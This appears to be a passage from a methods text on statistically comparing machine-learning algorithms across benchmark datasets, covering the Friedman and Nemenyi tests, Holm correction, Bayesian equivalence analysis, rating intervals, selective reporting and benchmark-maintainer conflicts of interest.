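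An ordinary paired t-test also gives a significant difference here, with $t = 2.85$ against a threshold of 2.16. But a single unusual dataset can distort the result. Suppose tuning had raised the AUC on lymphography to 0.995 instead of 0.838. The evidence for tuning would be at least as good, yet $t$ would fall to 1.73, below the threshold, because the one large gain increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean. The Wilcoxon sums would not change, since lymphography already has the highest rank.

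The sign test needs even fewer assumptions because it ignores the size of the differences. Counting one of the ties as a win, tuning wins on 11 of 14 datasets. That is significant according to Demšar's table of critical values, but the exact probability of a result this lopsided is 5.7%, so the case is borderline.

Demšar also compared the tests on real results by drawing 1,000 samples of ten datasets from a collection of 40 and running each test on every sample. The Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than either. He could not tell which of these findings were correct. Different samples often gave different conclusions, and he recommends using as many suitable datasets as possible.

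He also argues against counting only the datasets on which a difference is significant. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Counting only significant wins would score this as a draw, even though chance could plausibly explain any single win but not all 1,000.

### Several algorithms: the Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Seven algorithms make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the 21 tests were independent, at least one test at the 5% level would be significant about 66% of the time. Demšar therefore recommends starting with the Friedman test, which asks whether there is any difference among the $k$ algorithms at all. With mean ranks $\bar r_j$ over $N$ datasets, its statistic is

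$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j \bar r_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

It is zero if all the mean ranks are equal and grows as they spread out. If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. It calls two algorithms different if their mean ranks differ by at least the critical difference

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ depends on the number of algorithms and allows for the number of pairs. For five algorithms, $q$ is 2.728, so on 20 datasets

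$$CD = 2.728\,\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 6}{6 \times 20}} = 2.728 \times 0.5 = 1.36$$

The Friedman and Nemenyi tests can disagree. Demšar ran four versions of C4.5 on the 14 datasets, one untuned and the others with the leaf size, a pruning setting, or both tuned. Their mean ranks were 3.143, 2.000, 2.893 and 1.964. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any pair, because the largest gap in mean rank was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. The Nemenyi test corrects for all six pairwise comparisons, whereas a researcher who had decided beforehand to compare only the tuned versions with the untuned one would need to correct for three. With that smaller correction, the version with both settings tuned was significantly better than the untuned one.

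Papers usually show the results in a critical difference diagram, in which algorithms sit along a line by mean rank and a bar joins each group whose members don't differ significantly. In the diagrams Erickson and colleagues drew for TabArena, the leading group always included at least one neural network and at least one boosted-tree model.

Readers often take a shared bar to mean that methods are equivalent, which the test can't show. For example, the abstract of *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, which compares six foundation models and six ways of combining them on 153 datasets, places three of the combinations and the best single model in one "equivalence group". If the test covered all 12 methods, two of them could have mean ranks 1.3 apart and still share a bar. Demšar insists on saying only that the data are not sufficient to reach a conclusion about such a pair.

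### How many datasets a comparison needs

For ten algorithms, $q$ is 3.164. Setting the critical difference to one rank and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = 3.164^2 \times \frac{10 \times 11}{6} \approx 184$$

Very few suites have that many datasets. The table shows the critical difference for suites of 20 datasets and for suites the size of TabArena (51) and BeyondArena (142).

| Algorithms | 20 datasets | 51 datasets | 142 datasets | Datasets needed for a gap of one rank |
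|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 38 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 184 |

Much of the increase in the last column comes from a change of scale. A difference of one rank corresponds to 11 percentage points of win rate among ten algorithms and 25 points among five. On 20 datasets, the critical difference is about 34 points of win rate in both cases.

Win rates can also help plan a comparison of two algorithms. The next table shows roughly how many datasets the sign test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column is for a comparison that is one of the 45 pairs among ten algorithms and must pass the strictest threshold, 0.05/45.

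| Better algorithm's true win rate | Single planned comparison | One of 45 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 420 |
| 70% | 47 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 43 |

TabArena's ratings predict that ensembled RealMLP beats ensembled CatBoost on 61% of datasets, but its 51 datasets are far too few to confirm this advantage by counting wins. The Wilcoxon test usually needs fewer datasets than counting wins does, because it also uses the size of the differences.

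### Two algorithms that tie until others join

The Nemenyi test depends on mean ranks, and an algorithm's mean rank depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison, as the copies of model B showed. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that this can change the verdict on a pair. They invented accuracies for five algorithms on 20 datasets:

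| | Datasets 1 to 10 | Datasets 11 to 20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 2.5 |
| C | 55% | 45% | 4.5 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 2.5 |
| E | 65% | 90% | 1.5 |

A and B each win on ten datasets by 30 points, so any test of the two alone gives $p = 1$, which is no evidence of a difference. When C, D and E are added to the comparison, the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5. (The original example gives the best algorithm the highest rank, so the mean ranks there are 2 and 3.5, but the gap is the same.) The threshold for five algorithms on 20 datasets is about 1.4, so the difference is now significant in B's favor. This happens because D and E beat A on all 20 datasets but beat B only on the last ten, where B was already losing to A.

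The same mechanism can hide a real difference. In another example, B is truly better than A, and the three other algorithms are far better than both. On 20 datasets, the sign test detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, while the mean-rank test detects it less than 5% of the time. The threshold for mean ranks is $\sqrt 5$ times as large with five algorithms as with two, but the gap between A and B is the same.

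The effect also appears in real results. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven classifiers on 54 datasets and compared naive Bayes with an extension of it, hidden naive Bayes, in every group of four classifiers that included both. The difference was significant in seven of the ten groups. A Wilcoxon test on the pair gives $p = 0.0002$ regardless of which other classifiers are present.

### Pairwise tests and the Holm correction

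Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend testing each pair with the Wilcoxon test or the sign test, then correcting for the number of pairs. The usual method is the Holm correction. With $m$ pairs, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less, however the tests depend on one another.

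The Holm correction still lets other algorithms influence a pair, through the thresholds. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, published Wilcoxon p-values for five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. All pairs that include the weakest one, ResNet, have p-values of 0.0001 or less and pass easily. The next four pairs are the interesting ones:

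| Pair | p-value | Threshold with all five | Threshold without ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | not reached | 0.0500 |

In a comparison of all five classifiers, MultiROCKET is not significantly better than H-InceptionTime. Removing ROCKET from the comparison makes the difference significant, even though the results for MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime are unchanged.

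Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues tested how often the other algorithms in a comparison change which differences are significant. They took four strong classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19, which gives 3,876 combinations. The original four showed four distinct patterns of significant differences, and the most common pattern occurred in less than half of the combinations. The developer of a new algorithm can exploit this by adding enough other algorithms to a study, which makes it easier to report that the new one is "not significantly worse" than the best.

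The Multi-Comparison Matrix is a table with a cell for each pair of algorithms. Each cell gives the mean difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For example, the cell comparing MultiROCKET with ROCKET shows that MultiROCKET is 1.2 percentage points more accurate on average, with 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and $p = 0.0023$. The matrix orders algorithms by mean score. Adding or removing an algorithm doesn't change the entries for the others. However, mean scores require all the datasets to share a scale.

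Without the correction, about two of the 45 pairs among ten equally good algorithms would differ significantly by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept these false positives because they regard the p-value as a description of how consistently two algorithms differ on the benchmark, and doubt that it is very informative about new data. They argue that researchers choose and adjust their algorithms on the same datasets, and that a proper correction would have to count every discarded variant.

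The two positions can be reconciled. A suite can publish the uncorrected p-values, which are stable, and researchers who want to claim that one algorithm beats several others can apply the Holm correction to the comparisons they chose in advance.

### What a p-value cannot say

Ten years after his paper on the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests, Demšar co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which recommends abandoning significance tests. The paper argues that researchers want to know how probable it is that one algorithm is better, given the results, and by how much. A p-value is instead the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two algorithms were exactly equal. Two algorithms are also practically never exactly equal, so with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant.

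They illustrate this with naive Bayes and AODE, another extension of it, on individual datasets. On data about hepatitis, the corrected t-test gave $p = 0.077$ from 15 of the cross-validation scores and $p = 0.048$ from all 100. The result became significant at the 5% level even though the two classifiers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The p-value also can't distinguish between two quite different situations. It was almost the same on two other datasets, 0.62 and 0.60. On one, nearly all the differences were below one point, which suggests that the classifiers are equivalent. On the other, the differences varied widely, so the classifiers might well differ.

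Their alternative is a Bayesian analysis with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers they suggest one point of accuracy either way. The analysis then gives three probabilities. On one dataset, AODE was better by more than a point with a probability of 79%, naive Bayes was better by more than a point with 13%, and the two were practically equivalent with 9%. (The figures don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

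Benavoli and colleagues repeated this for all ten pairs of five classifiers on 54 datasets and drew a conclusion about a pair only when one of the three probabilities exceeded 95%.

| Corrected t-test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The 74 comparisons are the clearest gain, because a significance test cannot establish that two algorithms are equivalent. Based on the 51 and the 6, more than a quarter of the significant results gave no good evidence of a difference that matters.

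A Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test does the same across datasets. It takes every pair of datasets, averages the two differences, and records whether the average falls above, inside or below the region of equivalence. In the C4.5 example, with a region of 0.01 AUC either way, 59% of the averages are above the region, meaning tuning is better, 41% are inside it and none are below. The test then repeats the count thousands of times with random weights on the datasets, to reflect uncertainty about which datasets the suite contains. Gains above 0.01 make up the largest share in about 70% of these rounds. The ordinary Wilcoxon test was clearly significant, so the evidence that tuning helps is strong, but the evidence that it helps by more than 0.01 is only moderate.

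A difference can also be probable without being statistically significant. For ROCKET and InceptionTime on the 108 time-series datasets, the Wilcoxon test gives $p = 0.15$, which many authors would report as no difference. According to Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, the Bayesian test gives a 78% probability that ROCKET is meaningfully better and a 17% probability that the two are practically equivalent, so ROCKET is the better choice for someone who has to pick one.

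Corani and colleagues acknowledge that the region of practical equivalence has no uniquely correct limits, so the analyst has to choose them from experience. One point of accuracy is a small difference if the error rate is 30% and a large one if it is 1%, and a suite that mixes AUC, log-loss and RMSE needs a separate region for each metric. Most of the method's benefit comes from the region, and little from the Bayesian calculation. On a single dataset, the neutral prior that Benavoli and colleagues use gives the same distribution as the corrected t-test. A researcher who prefers conventional statistics can therefore get much of the same information by checking whether a confidence interval lies inside or outside the region.

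### What the intervals around Elo ratings cover

Leaderboards mostly show confidence intervals instead of significance tests. Erickson and colleagues give ensembled RealMLP a rating of 1,569, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 1,542 to 1,595. *TILE* (2026), a paper on tables with text columns, uses TabArena's rating code on its own 100 datasets. It resamples the datasets with replacement 200 times, refits all the ratings each time, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each model's ratings as the ends of the interval. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026) also report 200 bootstrap rounds for TabArena.

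Drawing whole datasets matters because results on the same dataset are related. If a model fails on a dataset, it loses to nearly every rival there. *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, the documentation for evaluma, a separate package that computes ratings in TabArena's style, describes drawing pairwise results within each dataset instead. Every dataset then appears in every round, so these intervals can't show how the ratings would change with other datasets. For the TALENT suite, *Thinking in Depth* reports intervals that reflect only the order in which the program processed the datasets, though in a table they look the same as the other two kinds.

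Even a correctly computed interval around one rating doesn't give the uncertainty of the gap between two models. TabArena anchors its ratings to the untuned random forest, so the forest's interval has zero width, and every other interval gives the uncertainty of the gap between a model and the forest. To compare RealMLP with TabM, a researcher should compute the gap between them in each round. *TILE* does this for its best model, which leads its strongest competitor by 342 points, with an interval from 284 to 408. The model led in all 200 rounds.

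The intervals capture noise in the individual scores, since that noise differs from dataset to dataset and so adds to the variation between rounds. They leave out anything that stays the same in every round:

- The list of competing models is fixed, although ratings depend on it.
- So are the tuning decisions. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that its intervals are conditional on the training recipes it selected, and it chose some learning rates by test performance on the same benchmark.
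- The bootstrap can draw only datasets that the curators admitted, so it can't reflect how a different kind of data would change the ratings.

Adding datasets would narrow the intervals slowly, because their width shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets. Halving TabArena's interval of 26 points either way would take about 200 datasets. Intervals are wider for parts of a suite, which contain fewer datasets. Prior Labs compared three foundation models on 116 BeyondArena datasets and cautions that wide intervals leave some differences on individual kinds of data uncertain.

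The intervals describe average performance, which is of limited use to someone with one new table. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, instead estimate the range of ranks a model would have on a new dataset. On each dataset, they test every pair of models to find each model's plausible ranks. For each model, they then sort the lower ends of these ranges across all datasets, sort the upper ends separately, and cut off the extremes of both lists. If new datasets come from the same source as the old ones, the resulting range has a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the model's true rank. For TabArena, they chose settings that guarantee only a 45% chance, much lower than the usual 95%.

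RealMLP and CatBoost had identical rank ranges for a new dataset, but for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was clear on some, especially regression tasks, and uncertain on others. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that RealMLP is likely to do better than CatBoost on a new regression dataset. This conclusion needs some caution because their tests on each dataset treat the cross-validation scores as independent, which probably makes the ranges too narrow on small tables.

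## Selective reporting and the upkeep of suites

A significance test assumes that the researcher would have reported the same analysis whatever the results. If the researcher chose the analysis after seeing the results, the test can be misleading even if every published score is correct.

When a developer compares a new algorithm with an equally good existing one on 20 datasets, the new algorithm needs 15 wins for significance under the sign test, and it gets them by luck 2% of the time. The developer might then remove three datasets on which it lost, each for a plausible reason, such as being tiny, being old or having many missing values. With 17 datasets, 13 wins are enough, and the new algorithm reaches significance 13% of the time, even though the remaining scores are all valid and the sign test is a reasonable choice for 17 datasets.

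Choosing the aggregation formula after seeing the results has a similar effect. In the invented five-dataset matrix, model A has the best mean rank and model B has the best mean error, so either model's developer could pick a defensible formula that puts their own model first.

Unequal tuning effort can matter even more. The ratings in TabArena's first leaderboard predict that tuned and ensembled RealMLP would win on 89% of datasets against LightGBM with default settings, but on only 55% against tuned and ensembled LightGBM. A paper that compared a tuned new network with default boosted trees could therefore report a large advantage where a fair comparison would show a small one.

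Copying a competing model's results from an older paper saves computing, but those results may come from different splits, preprocessing or competitors. TabM's rating was 1,552 in that first leaderboard and 1,171 in the later one in the TabAbax report. It fell because many stronger models had joined, though other changes to the leaderboard may have contributed. Comparing the old rating with the 1,957 of the newer model Kumo-Tabular would put the gap at 405 points instead of 786.

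### One set of runs, 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much freedom researchers have in a single study. They took a comparison that two of them had helped to publish in 2020, of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. It used 18 datasets that combine clinical records with several kinds of molecular measurement. They kept the original results and varied four choices:

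| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or only those below or above the median on one of four characteristics, such as the number of patients | 9 |
| Score | Integrated Brier score (a Brier score averaged over time) or C-index (how well a model orders patients by risk) | 2 |
| Failed runs | Four ways of filling in the missing scores, such as the average of the successful runs or the score of a random guess | 4 |
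| Aggregation | Mean, median, mean rank or number of datasets won | 4 |

This gives $9 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 288$ rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four ranked second at best. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, ranked as high as third even though it doesn't use any information about the individual patient. Ten methods came last or joint last at least once.

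Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who favours one method and makes one choice at a time, always picking the option that ranks it best. The researcher first chooses how to fill in failed runs, then the aggregation, then the score and finally the datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes.

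Nießl and colleagues found that the rankings changed most with the choice of score and datasets and least with the treatment of failed runs. When they drew random subsets of the datasets, smaller subsets gave more variable rankings, as the work on the benchmark lottery would suggest.

Their result comes from one study in which many methods performed almost equally well, and ranks exaggerate small differences. A simple reference model that used only clinical variables came first or second in about half of the combinations, so some rankings were easier to produce than others. Still, the leading models in a benchmark normally have close results, and the choice of analysis can then easily decide the winner.

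A suite with fixed datasets, scores and aggregation removes most, but not all, of the freedom to report selectively. *Beyond IID* allows authors to base a claim on any part of BeyondArena that is large enough to support it, and to report whichever of four measures suits their question. With 12 sub-benchmarks, there are 48 possible headline results. Authors can avoid the problem by announcing their choice before running any experiments.

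Erickson and colleagues go further and consider a new model worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one dataset. They want to encourage models that are useful in special cases, which is a good aim. But if a new model joined 16 equally good ones, luck alone would put it first on at least one of 51 datasets about 95% of the time. The rule makes sense only if the win is large compared with the noise and holds up on new splits or, better, on similar datasets.

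### Comparisons by people with no method of their own

Developers seldom publish comparisons in which their own method loses. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) examined 55 articles from seven journals that compared classification methods on real data. Forty-three of the articles introduced a new method, and none reported that the new method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

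Some selective reporting is harmless, since people drop ideas that don't work. However, it can also make a useless idea look good. If ten teams independently test a method that is no better than its rivals, and each has a 2.5% chance of a significant win by luck, there is a 22% chance that at least one team gets such a win and publishes it while the others move on.

Boulesteix and colleagues also describe how honest researchers favour their own work. They tend to accept poor results from a rival's program but look for a bug when their own program performs poorly. They also improve a new method by trial and error on the same datasets they later use to compare it with its rivals, so it fits those datasets better than it would fit others.

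Their remedy is the neutral comparison study, which has to meet three conditions:

- Its main purpose is the comparison, so it does not introduce a new method.
- Its authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is less suitable than a consultant who has used several of them.
- The authors choose the scores, methods and datasets in a rational way.

On this view, the comparison in a paper about a new method only illustrates that the method is promising, and other teams should rank the methods. Boulesteix and colleagues advise caution even in using such a paper to rank the older methods against each other. Their reason is that its authors, while favouring none of the older methods, probably spent little time getting each one to work well.

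### The dispute over 179 classifiers

The study that Painsky reanalysed meets these conditions fairly well. In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) compared 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets, nearly all from the UCI repository. They proposed no new classifier, and they avoided picking favourable datasets by using the whole repository except for large datasets and some with practical problems. They concluded that the random forest, which averages many decision trees, was clearly the best family, but their own tests showed no significant difference between the best random forest and the second-best classifier, a support vector machine (SVM).

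*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) reports several errors in the comparison by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues. On 102 of the datasets, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues chose each classifier's settings by its accuracy on a random half of the rows, then cross-validated on all the rows. Half of the test rows had therefore already influenced the settings, which probably inflated the scores of the tuned classifiers.

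The cross-validation was also faulty, because its four test sets overlapped. On the smallest dataset, with ten rows, two rows appeared in three test sets each, two appeared once, and the other six never appeared.

In addition, when a classifier failed to run on a dataset, its average left that dataset out. Different classifiers thus had averages over different datasets. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the eight leading classifiers on the datasets that all eight had completed. The top five were:

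| Classifier | Failed datasets | Published mean accuracy | Mean on shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine (a neural network) | 7 | 81.96% | 81.84% |
| Random forest, tuned with the caret package | 1 | 82.30% | 81.78% |
| Random forest, standard setting | 1 | 81.93% | 81.58% |
| Random forest, parallel version | 0 | 81.96% | 81.32% |
| SVM | 2 | 81.81% | 81.30% |

The neural network moves into first place, but its lead of 0.06 points is far too small to be meaningful, and it also failed most often.

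Fernández-Delgado and colleagues supported their claim that random forests were the best family partly by noting that three of the top five classifiers were random forests. According to Wainberg and colleagues, all three were the same R program with different wrappers and settings. The neural networks included a model designed to trade accuracy for speed, which lowered that family's average. Adding or removing such variants changes a family's standing but not the performance of its best member.

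Fernández-Delgado and colleagues added up the random forest's gains and losses in accuracy against the SVM over the datasets to show that it won by larger margins than it lost by. They reported 193.8 points gained and 139.8 lost, but these figures turned out to be for a different version of the random forest. For the version they named, the totals were 220.4 and 219.6, an average lead of 0.007 points per dataset.

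The correction overturned the conclusion that random forests were clearly best, but it did not show that any other family was better. The corrected averages still contain the tuning error, because Wainberg and colleagues recalculated published results without rerunning the classifiers. They could do this only because Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had put their data splits and results online.

The only neural network in the study that Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had developed, the fast model mentioned above, came last in its family, so favouritism doesn't explain the errors. Nobody can know 179 classifiers well, and even neutral authors can make mistakes with software they barely know.

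### Maintainers with models in the ranking

TabArena and BeyondArena involve model developers closely, and both papers declare the resulting interests. David Holzmüller, a maintainer of the suites, co-developed RealMLP, TabICL and TabICLv2. Lennart Purucker, another maintainer, and Frank Hutter co-developed the TabPFN models. Four *Beyond IID* authors have ties to Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, and three TabArena authors develop AutoGluon, TabArena's reference pipeline.

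Three of BeyondArena's 11 models (RealMLP, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2) share at least one author with the BeyondArena paper. Each of the three comes first on at least one of the suite's measures.

The dispute over the 179 classifiers provides the best argument for this arrangement, since people who know a model well are less likely to run it badly. There is also evidence that the maintainers have not simply favored their own models. Their preprocessing of grouped data and the way they fill in missing results both put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. Their main finding, that foundation models perform worse than older ones on large and grouped data, does not help a company that sells foundation models.

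Expert help can bias a comparison because some models get more of it than others. Erickson and colleagues thank outside developers of TabM, TabICL, ModernNCA (another neural network) and the explainable boosting machine for feedback and code, but no developers of XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. The AutoGluon team has long experience with these last three libraries, so the libraries may be at little disadvantage, but nobody has measured the effect. Maintainers also decide on time limits, search spaces and the treatment of failed runs. Several options are usually defensible, and Nießl and colleagues showed that such choices can change a close ranking without any intent to deceive. A declaration of interests helps readers look for bias but doesn't remove it.

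A better arrangement would let developers set up their own models while people without a model in the ranking choose the datasets and the rules. Nießl and colleagues also suggest blinding, or labelling the methods "A", "B" and so on until the analysis is finished. Blinding would work well for choosing a score or an aggregation formula, although running times and typical failures could reveal the identity of some models.

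### Keeping a suite current

Maintained suites address several of these problems by reducing the computation needed to compare models properly. The first TabArena experiments took about 15 years of machine time and BeyondArena's about 16, more than most research groups have available. Erickson and colleagues therefore save the validation and test predictions of every configuration. A developer runs only the new model and compares it with stored results on the same splits, instead of copying numbers from old papers or running competing models carelessly. Others can recalculate the ranking with a different metric, or simulate an ensemble, without training anything.

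The new model still takes a lot of compute to run. A full search requires about 1.3 million fits on TabArena and $51 \times 1{,}608 \approx 82{,}000$ on TabArena-Lite.

To join the leaderboard, a developer submits the results, the code that produced them, a description of the model and a signed statement that they used the test data properly. Unverified results go on a separate leaderboard. If the developer asks for verification, the maintainers review the code and rerun a random sample of outer splits from different datasets. If someone had altered the results on 10% of the splits, rerunning 20 random ones would catch it about 88% of the time. Rerunning can't detect whether a developer chose the model's default settings using its test scores on the suite, since those results would still reproduce.

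Updates also need version numbers, because a rating quoted without its version or date can't be checked against a leaderboard that keeps changing. Curators remove flawed datasets, as BeyondArena's curators did with two from TabArena, and adding new models changes every Elo rating. In August 2026, TabArena's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed a leaderboard updated that month for both random-split and other data.

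### A field that tunes itself to one suite

A popular suite creates a slower kind of selective reporting, because developers keep the ideas that improve their scores on it. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a model that are equally good in general, and their average accuracies on the suite's 51 datasets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best variant will beat the average one by about 0.9 points on the suite but have no advantage on new datasets. With 142 datasets of the same kind, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points and the illusory gain to about 0.6. Nested cross-validation does not prevent this, because it can happen even when each variant trains only on training rows. If dozens of teams do this for years, the leaderboard will overstate progress.

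There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. TabReliBench and TabArena broadly agree on the leading models, which suggests that the ranking has not become mostly an artefact. Adding new datasets with each version helps if the maintainers also report results on the new ones separately.

A suite can also narrow what a field works on. *Beyond IID* argues that standard tabular benchmarks mostly contain tasks that foundation models already handle very well, so researchers concentrate on small gains on those tasks and neglect harder problems. BeyondArena's large, temporal and grouped datasets are meant to correct this, but developers will adapt to them too.

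### What a comparison should report

Readers of a finished paper cannot detect most of the errors described in this section unless its authors disclose what they did. The list below applies both to papers that introduce a model and to neutral comparisons.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every dataset tried, with the reason for each removal | Dropping the datasets on which the new model loses |
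| The main score and aggregation formula, with proof that the authors fixed them before the experiments (for example, a public registration) | Choosing the formula that puts a favourite first |
| The ranking under other reasonable scores and formulas | Presenting a fragile lead as a solid one |
| Search space, number of trials, time limit and hardware for each algorithm | Comparing a tuned model with default rivals |
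| Which rows the authors used for tuning and which for testing | Scoring a model on rows that helped to choose its settings |
| Number of variants of the new model that the authors tried on the suite | Passing off the luckiest variant as a typical one |
| Failed runs for each algorithm, and how the authors filled them in | Averaging each algorithm over a different set of datasets |
| All entries in each family, with near-copies marked | Calling a family best because it has more entries |
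| Whether the authors ran each rival or copied its scores, with the suite's version | Comparing results from different data, splits or competitors |
| Real tables in a model's pretraining data | Mistaking memorised rows for skill |
| Scores for each dataset and split, with predictions and code | Leaving errors that nobody else can find |
| The authors' links to any ranked model | Treating an interested comparison as a neutral one |
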